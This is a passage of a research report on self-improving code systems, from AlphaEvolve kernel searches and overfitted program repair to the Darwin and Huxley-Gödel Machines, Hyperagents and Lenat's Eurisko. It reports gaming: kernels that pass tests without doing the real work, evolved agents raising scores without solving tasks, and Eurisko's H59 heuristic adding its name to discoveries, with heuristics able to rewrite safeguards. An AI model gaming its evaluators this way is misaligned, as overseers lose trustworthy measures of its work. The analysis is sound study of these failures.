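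The published figures for AlphaEvolve imply that the gains from speeding up one kernel are moderate. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7 per cent less time. If that shortened training by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5.3 per cent of training time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that. A second 23 per cent speedup of the same kernel would save about 0.8 per cent of the original training time, and a third would save less than 0.7 per cent. For larger savings, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up other kernels, and the easy ones may not matter much. *Kernel Forge* (2026), which tested kernel search on complete AI models, found that the largest speedups often came in operations that take little of the total time, because experts had already tuned the operations that take most of it.

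A 1 per cent saving also doesn't make the next Gemini better at proposing code. Google gets the same model one day earlier in a 100-day training run, or can use the saved computing to train a slightly larger one. People decide which, and they also choose AlphaEvolve's problems, write its evaluators and install its results. The loop is therefore only weakly closed, because a kept change reaches the improver through people, after months, and probably affects later searches too little to measure. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that the search cut work on the kernel from several months to a few days, while Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the work had taken weeks.

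Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since said that recursive self-improvement played a major part in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later ones. That covers far more than a search for faster kernels, so his remark isn't evidence of a larger gain from AlphaEvolve.

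A single search can also contain tighter loops. In AlphaEvolve, a meta prompt that leads to good programs survives and shapes later proposals. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) goes further and trains the proposing model while it works on a problem, over 50 rounds of 512 attempts. But changing the model may not be the best way to use what a search has learned. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) got better results on five tasks by improving a written memory and leaving the model unchanged. This also used over 80 per cent less computation on the three tasks where the researchers measured it.

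CompoundingKernel had a loop with a much larger measured effect. Some of its agents looked for faults in the surrounding software, and people approved their fixes. Early in the run, agents were queuing for chips that were busy only 13 per cent of the time, because each agent reserved a chip while compiling. After a restart with compilation moved out of the reserved time and several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. This improved the system that does the improving, but the gain came from removing waste. A chip that is busy 13 per cent of the time can do at most about 7.7 times as much of the same work, so the system could not repeat such a gain for long.

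In all these searches the job stays fixed, unlike in agents that evolve their own code for a wide range of tasks. A loop could run away only under certain conditions, and a faster kernel alone does not meet them.

### Code that passes the tests and is still wrong

Suppose a shop gives 10 per cent off orders of $100 or more, but its program gives the discount only above $100. The failing test expects a $100 order to cost $90. A repair system could change "more than" to "at least", or it could add a line that returns 90 whenever the total is exactly 100. Both patches pass the test, but the second would give the wrong price if the shop later changed its discount. A third patch that charges $90 for every order from $95 to $100 would also pass, though it already gives the wrong price for orders under $100. Researchers call patches like the second and third overfitted, because they fit the tests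 but not the purpose behind them.

Early program-repair systems produced many incorrect patches. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. Three years later Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT examined the patches and judged that GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the bugs. For 37 of the 55, the patched programs did not give the right outputs on the tests. Errors in the testing scripts had hidden this, and some scripts checked only whether a program had finished normally. Most patches amounted to deleting a feature, which removes its bugs too. Qi's group built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it fixed at least as many bugs as GenProg.

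Another 2015 study, by Edward Smith and colleagues, tested repair systems on small programs written by students. The researchers gave the systems one set of tests for each program and held back a second set. Patches that passed every test in the first set passed only about 64 to 72 per cent of the second, depending on the system.

Repair systems choose wrong patches partly because wrong patches far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a search space contains a million patches, of which one is correct, and the tests catch 99.9 per cent of the wrong ones. About 1,000 wrong patches will pass, so a system that stops at the first patch that passes will nearly always choose a wrong one. In 2016 Fan Long and Martin Rinard found this pattern in real repair systems. There was typically no more than one correct patch per bug, while wrong patches that passed the tests were often hundreds of times as common.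 Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but the systems sometimes found fewer correct patches when searching them.

Language models improve the odds because they mostly propose changes that a programmer might make, but they don't remove the problem. In 2025 Wang, Pradel and Liu checked patches by three systems for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. They found that 7.8 per cent of the patches had been counted as correct although they failed the developers' full set of tests. Together with other errors, this had raised the systems' reported success rates by about six percentage points.

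Kernel searches have the same weakness, and a wrong answer can earn a large reward. Qu and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of KernelBench, an older benchmark, in which stricter checks cut the best model's average result from 1.43 times the original speed to 0.88 times, a slowdown. SOL-ExecBench reports that 14.5 per cent of the kernels from its own agents were rejected for gaining speed without doing the real work. CompoundingKernel reports that about 4 per cent of the record-setting kernels checked during one period of its run had passed the official tests but failed on extra input sizes or extreme values.

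In some cases, whether code is acceptable depends more on the rules than on the code. For part of the run, CompoundingKernel's agents wrote kernels that timed several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. ATLAS does much the same when someone installs it, and such tuning is the library's purpose. Qu and colleagues classed the kernels' self-timing as a way of cheating the benchmark and banned it. An agent then replaced the timing runs in one kernel with a fixed table of choices, which made that kernel 6 per cent slower until later changes recovered the loss.

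The most direct remedy is to keep some tests out of the search, as Google did with half of its matrix shapes. If the results of those tests influence which candidates survive, the search can overfit to them as well. Another remedy is to use evidence other than tests. Long and Rinard trained a statistical model on patches that people had written and used it to try the most human-looking candidates first, and this approach found more correct fixes.

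Proof would be better where possible, but Qu and colleagues found that existing tools can't model the B200's newest operations, which run at the same time as other instructions. Human experts reviewed AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code and confirmed that it was correct for every input, but CompoundingKernel's agents write kernels faster than anyone can read them, and the median kernel is about 7,000 lines long.

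Stricter checks sometimes make the measured result worse. CompoundingKernel's best solution to one problem ran at 1.62 times the baseline speed but overflowed its number format on extreme inputs, and the correct replacement at first ran at only 0.48 times the baseline. In another problem, the fastest early kernel ran at 5.73 times the baseline but made rounding errors that grew with the size of the input. Fixing them cut the speed to 4.17 times the baseline. The search then built on the corrected version and reached 15.2 times.

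## General evolutionary learning

AlphaEvolve and CompoundingKernel evolve code for one job at a time. General evolutionary learning uses the same basic process but isn't tied to a single job. The programs it selects can include the code that writes the next programs.

### One generation, step by step

Suppose a search has to find the formula x² + x, given only the correct outputs for x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 2, 6 and 12. It starts with a population of four formulas and evaluates each one by adding up the errors in its three outputs.

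| Formula | Outputs for 1, 2 and 3 | Total error | Chance of selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x × 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 4 | 37.2 |
| x × x | 1, 4, 9 | 6 | 26.6 |
| x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 11 | 15.5 |

The next step is selection. This search draws two parents at random, weighting each formula by 1/(1 + error), so good formulas are more likely to reproduce but poor ones still have a chance. Variation then produces a child that differs from its parents. Mutation changes part of a program at random, and crossover puts part of one parent into the other. If the parents are x + x and x × x, crossover can replace the first x in x + x with x × x, producing the child (x × x) + x, which has no error. Through inheritance, the child keeps the rest of its parents' code, and later changes build on it.

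The search draws this pair of parents about 11 per cent of the time. No single crossover between the best formula in the table, x × 3, and any of the four gives x² + x, so a search that bred only from its best program would have needed a lucky mutation to reach x² + x.

This example is still a narrow search because it has one target. A general search has an open-ended program space. Programs can grow to any length that fits in memory, and nobody specifies in advance everything they should do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the aim of open-endedness to artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the endless novelty of biological evolution on a computer.

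The variation rules of a general search can evolve too. Suppose each program contains a line that sets how often copying changes an instruction. A program with a rate of one in 50 might have a child with a rate of one in 200. No evaluator scores this rate directly, so it spreads only if the programs that carry it have successful descendants, which may take many generations to show.

### The early record

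Genetic programming, the method in the example, dates from the 1980s and was popularized by the computer scientist John Koza. His group used it to design electronic circuits, some of which duplicated previously patented inventions. These searches were narrow because people had specified what each circuit should do. In a 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more general version, in which the programs that vary other programs would also evolve.

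Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, had no target. Ray put one 80-instruction program that only copied itself into a shared memory. The system flipped bits at random and deleted old programs when the memory filled up, so survival was the only evaluator. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost their copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Some hosts then became resistant, and other programs evolved that copied themselves with only 22 instructions.

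Each Tierran program contained its own copying code, so mutations could change how it reproduced. Williams's self-compiling programs exposed more of the improver to selection, since each contained the compiler that built its offspring. They evolved an optimisation that lets a function call reuse its caller's memory when the call is the caller's last step. Such an improvement takes an extra generation to have its full effect, because the old compiler builds the first program that contains the new compiler, and only that program's offspring run as optimised code. After that, compiling again with the same compiler brings no further gain.

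### Why progress levelled off

In most of these systems, progress was fast at first and then slowed or stopped. One reason is that there was little left for the evaluator to reward. Tierra favoured programs that copied themselves quickly, and a program of 22 instructions has little left to cut. It did not reward programs for doing arithmetic. Avida, a later system, rewarded logical operations from a list written by people, and its programs evolved even the hardest one.

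Blind variation also has trouble with improvements that require several changes at once. Suppose a program allows 10,000 edits, and three of them together would add a useful feature. If each of the three helps a little by itself, selection can keep them one at a time, and the search will need about 18,000 attempts on average, or about five hours at one test a second. If none helps until all three are present, a search that tries three random edits at a time will succeed about once in 170 billion attempts, which would take over 5,000 years at the same rate.

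Genetic programming also had a problem with bloat, in which programs filled up with code that had no effect. Such code can protect a program, because a crossover that lands in it does no harm. But it also makes programs slower to test and means that more of the changes have no useful effect.

A language model can make all three edits in one proposal. Evolution through Large Models (Lehman et al., 2023) replaced random mutation with a model trained on code, and AlphaEvolve later did the same on a larger scale. The systems below apply the idea to an agent's own code.

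### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent, a Python program built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had one tool for running commands and another that could only display or overwrite whole files. The system uses test scores to judge changes to its code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

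The system could change the agent's Python code, including its prompts, its tools and the order in which it worked. It could not change the language model, the benchmarks, the rules for storing agents and choosing parents, or the step that suggested what to change.

In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement in the style of a bug report. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, the system tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on a further 140 if it is among the best so far. Any child that can still edit code stays in the archive, however low its score.

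The weight for choosing an agent as a parent is

1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves only 30 per cent but has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it. This keeps the search from spending all its time on one successful family.

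After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. The researchers ran a separate search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the subsets used during the search, both for the full system and for versions that lacked one part of it.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
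|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Only the best agent becomes a parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Only the latest working agent becomes a parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the increase was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The third row shows the version without self-modification. The search still produces new agents, but the starting agent writes all of them, so the improver never gets better. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, and self-modification added 11 more, so most of the improvement came from ordinary search with a fixed improver. The 11 points seem to reflect a better improver, since 51.3 per cent of the agents in the full run could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change.

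Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run without self-modification cost about $10,000. Gains in the run without self-modification had tapered off well before the end, so doubling its budget might not have closed the gap. The archive mattered even more than self-modification, since almost all the improvement on SWE-bench disappeared without it.

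The changes were ordinary software engineering that a programmer could have done. The agents swapped the crude file editor for one that could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. They added code to attempt a task several times and call the model again to choose the best result. Another change made the agent check whether a proposed fix was empty or altered only the tests, and try again if so. Zhang and colleagues note that the best agent performed about as well as OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks.

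Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot using OpenAI's o3-mini gained much less from the switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8 per cent against the starting agent's 35.6. Its evolution may mostly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

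OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), this was because models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws make a score of 50 per cent hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing two agents that use the same model, because both have seen the same problems and face the same faulty tests. Evolved agents have also sometimes raised their scores without doing the tasks.

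### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a better coder will also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks, so an agent's score accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score. The correlation was 0.444 for SICA, a similar system that always modifies its best agent.

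Several things could weaken the link. Scores from a few tasks depend partly on luck, as with the chess programs, so in a large archive several agents will look better than they are. A high-scoring agent may also have used up the easy improvements, or become so complicated that the next change is likely to break it. And some changes help only later. A more precise file editor may barely raise the current score but make dozens of later changes possible. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, two agents in the line that led to the best agent scored lower than their parents.

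The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent mostly by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent A passes six of ten tasks and its three children pass four, three and two. The pooled result is 15 out of 40, or 37.5 per cent. Agent B passes four of ten, but its children pass five, six and seven, which gives 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B as a parent, whereas a system that used only individual scores would favour A.

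After adjustments to keep the answer out of the prediction, this pooled estimate correlated at 0.778 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench when agents with more test results counted more. The correlation was 0.512 when every agent counted equally, only slightly better than SICA's 0.444. The advantage on Polyglot was large with both weightings.

As Wang and colleagues describe it, the success-story algorithm of the 1990s also judged self-modifications in hindsight, regularly undoing changes that had not led to a higher rate of reward. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps every change but becomes less likely to choose parents from unproductive families.

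The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by Thompson sampling, the method that the self-assembling web server used to choose designs. It also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on up to 60 tasks before making most other decisions, so 800 tests would cover only about 13 agents if each took all 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and can abandon a poor agent after a few failures. It creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is no more than *N*<sup>0.6</sup>, where *N* is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents.

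As before, the agents' code was writable, but the models, the benchmark and the search rules were fixed. In the SWE-bench experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the changes and the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. All three systems started from the same agent and had 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Processor-hours | Polyglot (%) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
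| SICA | 50.0 | Did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The experiments on all three systems cost about $5,000 in total. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. Its saving in processor time is much larger, but part of that comes from running many changes and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents. All three systems let agents modify themselves, so the results don't show how much self-modification contributed.

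A longer run provides better evidence that the search works. After 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the best agent solved 61.4 per cent, up from 53.2. Some of that gain could be overfitting, so the researchers also tried the agent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. It solved 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 34.8 for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6 per cent with the same model.

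Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which announced the earlier system, suggested that such agents might soon outperform hand-designed ones. On these unseen tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent performed about as well as hand-designed agents, though the comparison includes only agents built on GPT-5 mini. Changing the model made a bigger difference, with the same evolved agent solving 48.8 per cent when it used GPT-5.

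### Hyperagents

In these two systems, the task and the self-modification are both coding, so practice at one may help with the other. But an agent whose task is writing poetry could get much better at it without getting better at editing Python. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this by building each agent from a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which changes the code. Both are part of the same program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself.

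The system could change both agents' prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, and the way they called the language model. It could also change the step that decides what to modify, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model, the evaluator, the task data and the number of rounds stayed fixed, as did the choice of parents in the main experiments. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code in a given folder.

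On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The researchers then tried it on tasks other than ordinary coding, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns to move. The table gives median results from five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

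| Version | Paper decisions (accuracy, %) | Robot rewards (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 71.0 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59.0 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution written by people | 63.0 | 0.348 |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so the last 21 points of the rise from 0 to 71 per cent are better evidence of skill than the first 50. They came from changes such as explicit checklists and rules for borderline papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and a programmer could fix that in a few minutes. The version with a fixed meta agent also scored zero, mostly because the first meta agent was so poor that in a typical run it failed to correct the format in 100 rounds. A fixed meta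 agent with better instructions would be a harder test, and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to one. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted machine was not statistically significant on either job.

The robot task shows more clearly that the agents learned something beyond their training. They practised by writing reward functions that made a four-legged robot walk, and in the final test they had to write ones that made it raise its body as high as possible. The obvious choice, rewarding height, teaches the robot to stand tall and stay there. The evolved agents almost always wrote reward functions that taught it to jump, which requires crouching first.

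A full run of 100 rounds used about 83.6 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Changing the code took 33 million of them, and testing the agents took the rest.

### Measuring the improver

A rising score shows that the agents are getting better at their tasks, but the improver could be standing still. The Hyperagents experiments tested the improver separately by freezing a meta agent, letting it produce up to 50 new task agents for a job it had not seen, and measuring how far the chosen one improved on the starting agent. In symbols,

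improvement@50 = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent,

where a separate set of tasks determines which new agent counts as the best. The unfamiliar job was grading solutions to problems from mathematical olympiads.

The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of zero, while meta agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards achieved 0.63, or 63 percentage points. The researchers then transferred the two parts of the evolved program separately and found that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The evolved meta agent achieved 0.62 when working on the original task agent, while the original meta agent achieved only 0.10 when working on the evolved task agent.

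The evolved meta agents had written a tool for tracking scores across rounds and a memory for storing conclusions. In one note, they recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. In another, they recorded that version 66 had gone too far the other way, accepting 94 per cent of papers. Tracking scores and recording conclusions are useful in any engineering project, which is probably why they also helped with grading mathematics.

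But the starting agent again scored zero because of its format, so the evolved meta agents could easily improve on it. A stronger starting agent, a grader written by people, left much less room for improvement, and 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the test tasks from 67 to 70 per cent. The head start from earlier evolution also faded over time. After 200 rounds in which every version could keep modifying itself, agents that began with an evolved improver reached 64 per cent and agents that began from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

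Newer experiments also give mixed results. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) surveys several that compare an original improver with a revised one from the same starting point. In MetaRSI-v1, which can also update its model, the revised improver added 7.2 points in the second stage and the original added 4.9. After five stages, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points, but both improvers' gains shrank from stage to stage. In AIDE², an evolved research agent took over the job of improving agents from the one that had produced it. The two finished almost level, at about 0.780 and 0.782, so the comparison was inconclusive.

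### How general these systems are

The program space is about as general as possible, since Python can express any computation, but the searches have explored only a small part of it. Nearly all the published changes alter how an agent uses a fixed language model, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or a memory. The model could already program, and its training data presumably included plenty of advice on reviewing papers. Evolution found better ways to use what the model had already learned, so the model's ability limits how far these searches can go.

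The Darwin and Huxley versions optimise only for coding, but coding is much broader than making one kernel faster. An agent that can repair unfamiliar software can write programs for many purposes, including parts of itself. How well its skills transfer seems to depend on what it practised. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 per cent scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only slightly above the starting agent's 20 per cent. SWE-bench tasks are harder and often involve several files in a large project, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file, so agents may develop more widely useful habits by practising on SWE-bench.

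Both systems are therefore close to narrow code search. They belong with general evolutionary learning mainly because the programs under selection also write their successors. Hyperagents fits the category better, since it handled several kinds of task and its improver worked on a task it had never practised. People still selected the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and decided when to stop, much as Avida's designers wrote its list of rewards.

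Researchers have started to let agents change some of the fixed parts. In a preliminary experiment with Hyperagents, agents could also change the rule for choosing parents, but it is unclear whether they can reliably improve on a human-designed rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests letting agents rewrite the program that trains their language model. That would remove the most important limit on what they can become, but each round might then require training a model, which costs far more than editing a few Python files.

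## Expert systems that design code

An expert system that designs code uses knowledge of how programs work to determine what to write, and uses trials mainly to check the result. Evolved agents also draw on a language model's knowledge, but they rely heavily on selection to separate good edits from bad ones. Designers of expert systems have tried four sources of knowledge. Researchers in the 1970s wrote it down as rules, Eurisko tried to discover it, the Gödel machine would deduce it from axioms, and today's coding agents learn it from text.

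### Refining a specification into code

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in the field of automatic programming aimed to turn a specification, an exact description of what a program should do, into code. The usual method was refinement. The system takes an abstract step such as "sort the customers", uses a rule to replace it with simpler steps, and repeats this until every step is an ordinary instruction. Cordell Green's group at Stanford built PSI, whose coding component, PECOS, had about 400 rules. David Barstow wrote them by spelling out what programmers usually leave unsaid, such as the ways to store and search a collection of items.

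Suppose the specification asks for a list B with the same items as list A, in ascending order. A system with such rules could derive a program in four steps.

| Rule | Program so far |
|---|---|
| To build one collection from another, move the items one at a time | Start with B empty, and move items from A to B until A is empty |
| To end with a property, keep it true throughout | Do this so that B is in ascending order after every move |
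| To extend an ascending list, add an item at the end that is no smaller than the rest | Each time, move the smallest item in A to the end of B |
| To find the smallest item, go through the list and remember the smallest so far | Add an inner loop that does this |

The third step of this method, called selection sort, is safe because each item in B was the smallest in A when it moved, so nothing left in A can be smaller. If A contains 3, 1 and 2, then B holds first 1, then 1 and 2, and finally 1, 2 and 3.

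With a different rule at the third step, the program would take the first item in A and find its place in B. B would then grow from 3 to 1, 3 and then to 1, 2, 3, and the program would be an insertion sort. Both programs are correct, but they can differ in how many comparisons they make. For 1,000 items, selection sort always makes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. Insertion sort makes only 999 if the items are already in order and the program looks for each place from the end of B. Another component of PSI, Elaine Kant's LIBRA, estimated this kind of efficiency and chose between rules.

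If every rule is correct, every program that the rules can derive is also correct, so people can check the rules once instead of checking each program. The rules also produce few candidates. Five choices between two rules lead to at most 32 programs, all of which sort, whereas almost none of the 1.5 × 10<sup>51</sup> possible ten-order EDSAC programs do.

But people had to write the rules, and 400 rules covered only small textbook problems. They also had to write the specification, which for a large program can be about as hard as writing the code. Some systems of the period could do little beyond their own demonstration. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) harshly criticize PUP5, a program-writing system that Lenat built early in his career. It was bound to produce the one program he had built it to produce, so they learned nothing about intelligence from its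 success.

### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat's next program, AM, had no target. He gave it about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for exploring them. Each concept was a short piece of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of that concept. The test for "set of sets", for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places to get the concept "list of lists".

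Small edits like this often produced real mathematics, and AM rediscovered arithmetic. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat calls this success something of a fluke. Lisp can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change to one idea often yields another. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, its edits mostly stopped working. It also could not develop heuristics suited to the new topics it had found.

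Lenat designed Eurisko to fix this by treating heuristics as another subject to explore. The first results were terrible because each heuristic had a condition and an action, either of which could be more than a page of Lisp, so nearly any edit broke it. Over several years, Lenat split heuristics into dozens of small labelled parts called "slots". One slot contained a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another a more careful test, and others the actions to take. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko also defined new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

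Every concept, including every heuristic, also had a numerical "worth" between 0 and 1,000 and a record of its use. One heuristic was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to another heuristic, H12, by replacing an "and" in H12's quick relevance test with an "or". The new version passed that test much more often but was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another banned any generalisation of the quick test. Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed, tracked their results, and eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

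This is a closed loop in the report's terms, because a failed change led to new heuristics, which affected how Eurisko changed heuristics from then on.

### Winning a war game

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to design and build a fleet of warships under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows about 10<sup>50</sup> designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships.

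Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser, and proposed rules that could explain the difference. It tested these rules on records of earlier battles, and then on new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. Its changes were random at first, but the surviving rules increasingly guided them. One rule was to make designs nearly extreme. The final fleet had 96 of the permitted 100 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

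In a typical battle, the opponent's 20 ships sank 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost five. After the second exchange, the opponent had 11 ships left and Eurisko had 70. After two more, the opponent had one and Eurisko had 46. Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

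Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for this result and Eurisko about 40 per cent. During the program's 1,300-hour run, he went through its results about every 12 hours, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He also described the discoveries as loopholes in the game, not insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

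Eurisko's results in other fields were mixed. In work on three-dimensional computer chips, it found a compact device that computed two logical functions at once, but only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. In mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts over 500 hours and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 heuristics. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

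Eurisko's attempts to improve ordinary Lisp code show how little knowledge of programming it had. Lisp has a slow test, EQUAL, for whether two structures have the same contents, and a fast one, EQ, for whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few replacements made the code faster, but most introduced bugs, because two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ.

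### The heuristic that took credit for others' work

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Lenat and his colleagues found this out only when they watched H59 run.

Eurisko used these records to determine which heuristics to rely on, so H59 had raised its score without contributing anything. This required no concept of a score, since Eurisko's rules for assigning worth would favor even a random edit that happened to write to the list of discoverers. This kind of cheating was hard to stop because the heuristics could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually moved a small amount of code into the protected kernel, a "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

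Another heuristic declared that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted. Eurisko happened to delete that one early, which solved the problem.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Lenat's papers give little support for the common explanation that the kernel was to blame. The argument for it, which is reasonable in general, is that a system can improve itself only as fast as its slowest essential part allows, and the kernel could never improve.

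The kernel was small, and much of the code that made improvements was outside it. Lenat put the loop that chose topics, tasks and heuristics in the writable part so that Eurisko could improve it. He reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", which he blames on its poor understanding of programming and learning. Eurisko's lack of competence therefore limited its self-modification before the restrictions on what it could change did.

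Lenat's explanation of Eurisko's limits changed over time. In the 1983 paper, he considered a suitable way of representing knowledge even more necessary than new heuristics. Lenat and Brown also stress representation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded similarly, while building a successor at MIT, that the form of a concept has to be closely tied to its meaning. By 1987 Lenat had settled on a different cause. Lenat and Feigenbaum write that Eurisko was limited by the small amount of knowledge it started with, not by computing time or the number of methods. They compare Eurisko to a campfire that burns out because it is too far from any trees. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, argues that most learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows, and that Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old does.

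This fits the evidence better than the kernel does, particularly the bugs. But Lenat had an interest in the conclusion, because he was by then leading Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. He expected Cyc to be learning mostly on its own in about ten years. Cyc grew enormously but never reached that point, so a large store of handwritten facts was evidently not enough either.

The kernel might still have become a limit if Eurisko had got further. Removing it would be one way to test this, though judging by H59, the result would probably be more heuristics with undeserved scores. Such experiments are now possible. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the files sat behind a password in a Stanford archive until Lenat's death, and a user has since run Eurisko with almost no changes.

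### The Gödel machine

Eurisko kept a heuristic if its record looked good, so it could be fooled. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that would instead require a proof that a change would help. With that protection, the program could be allowed to rewrite every part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

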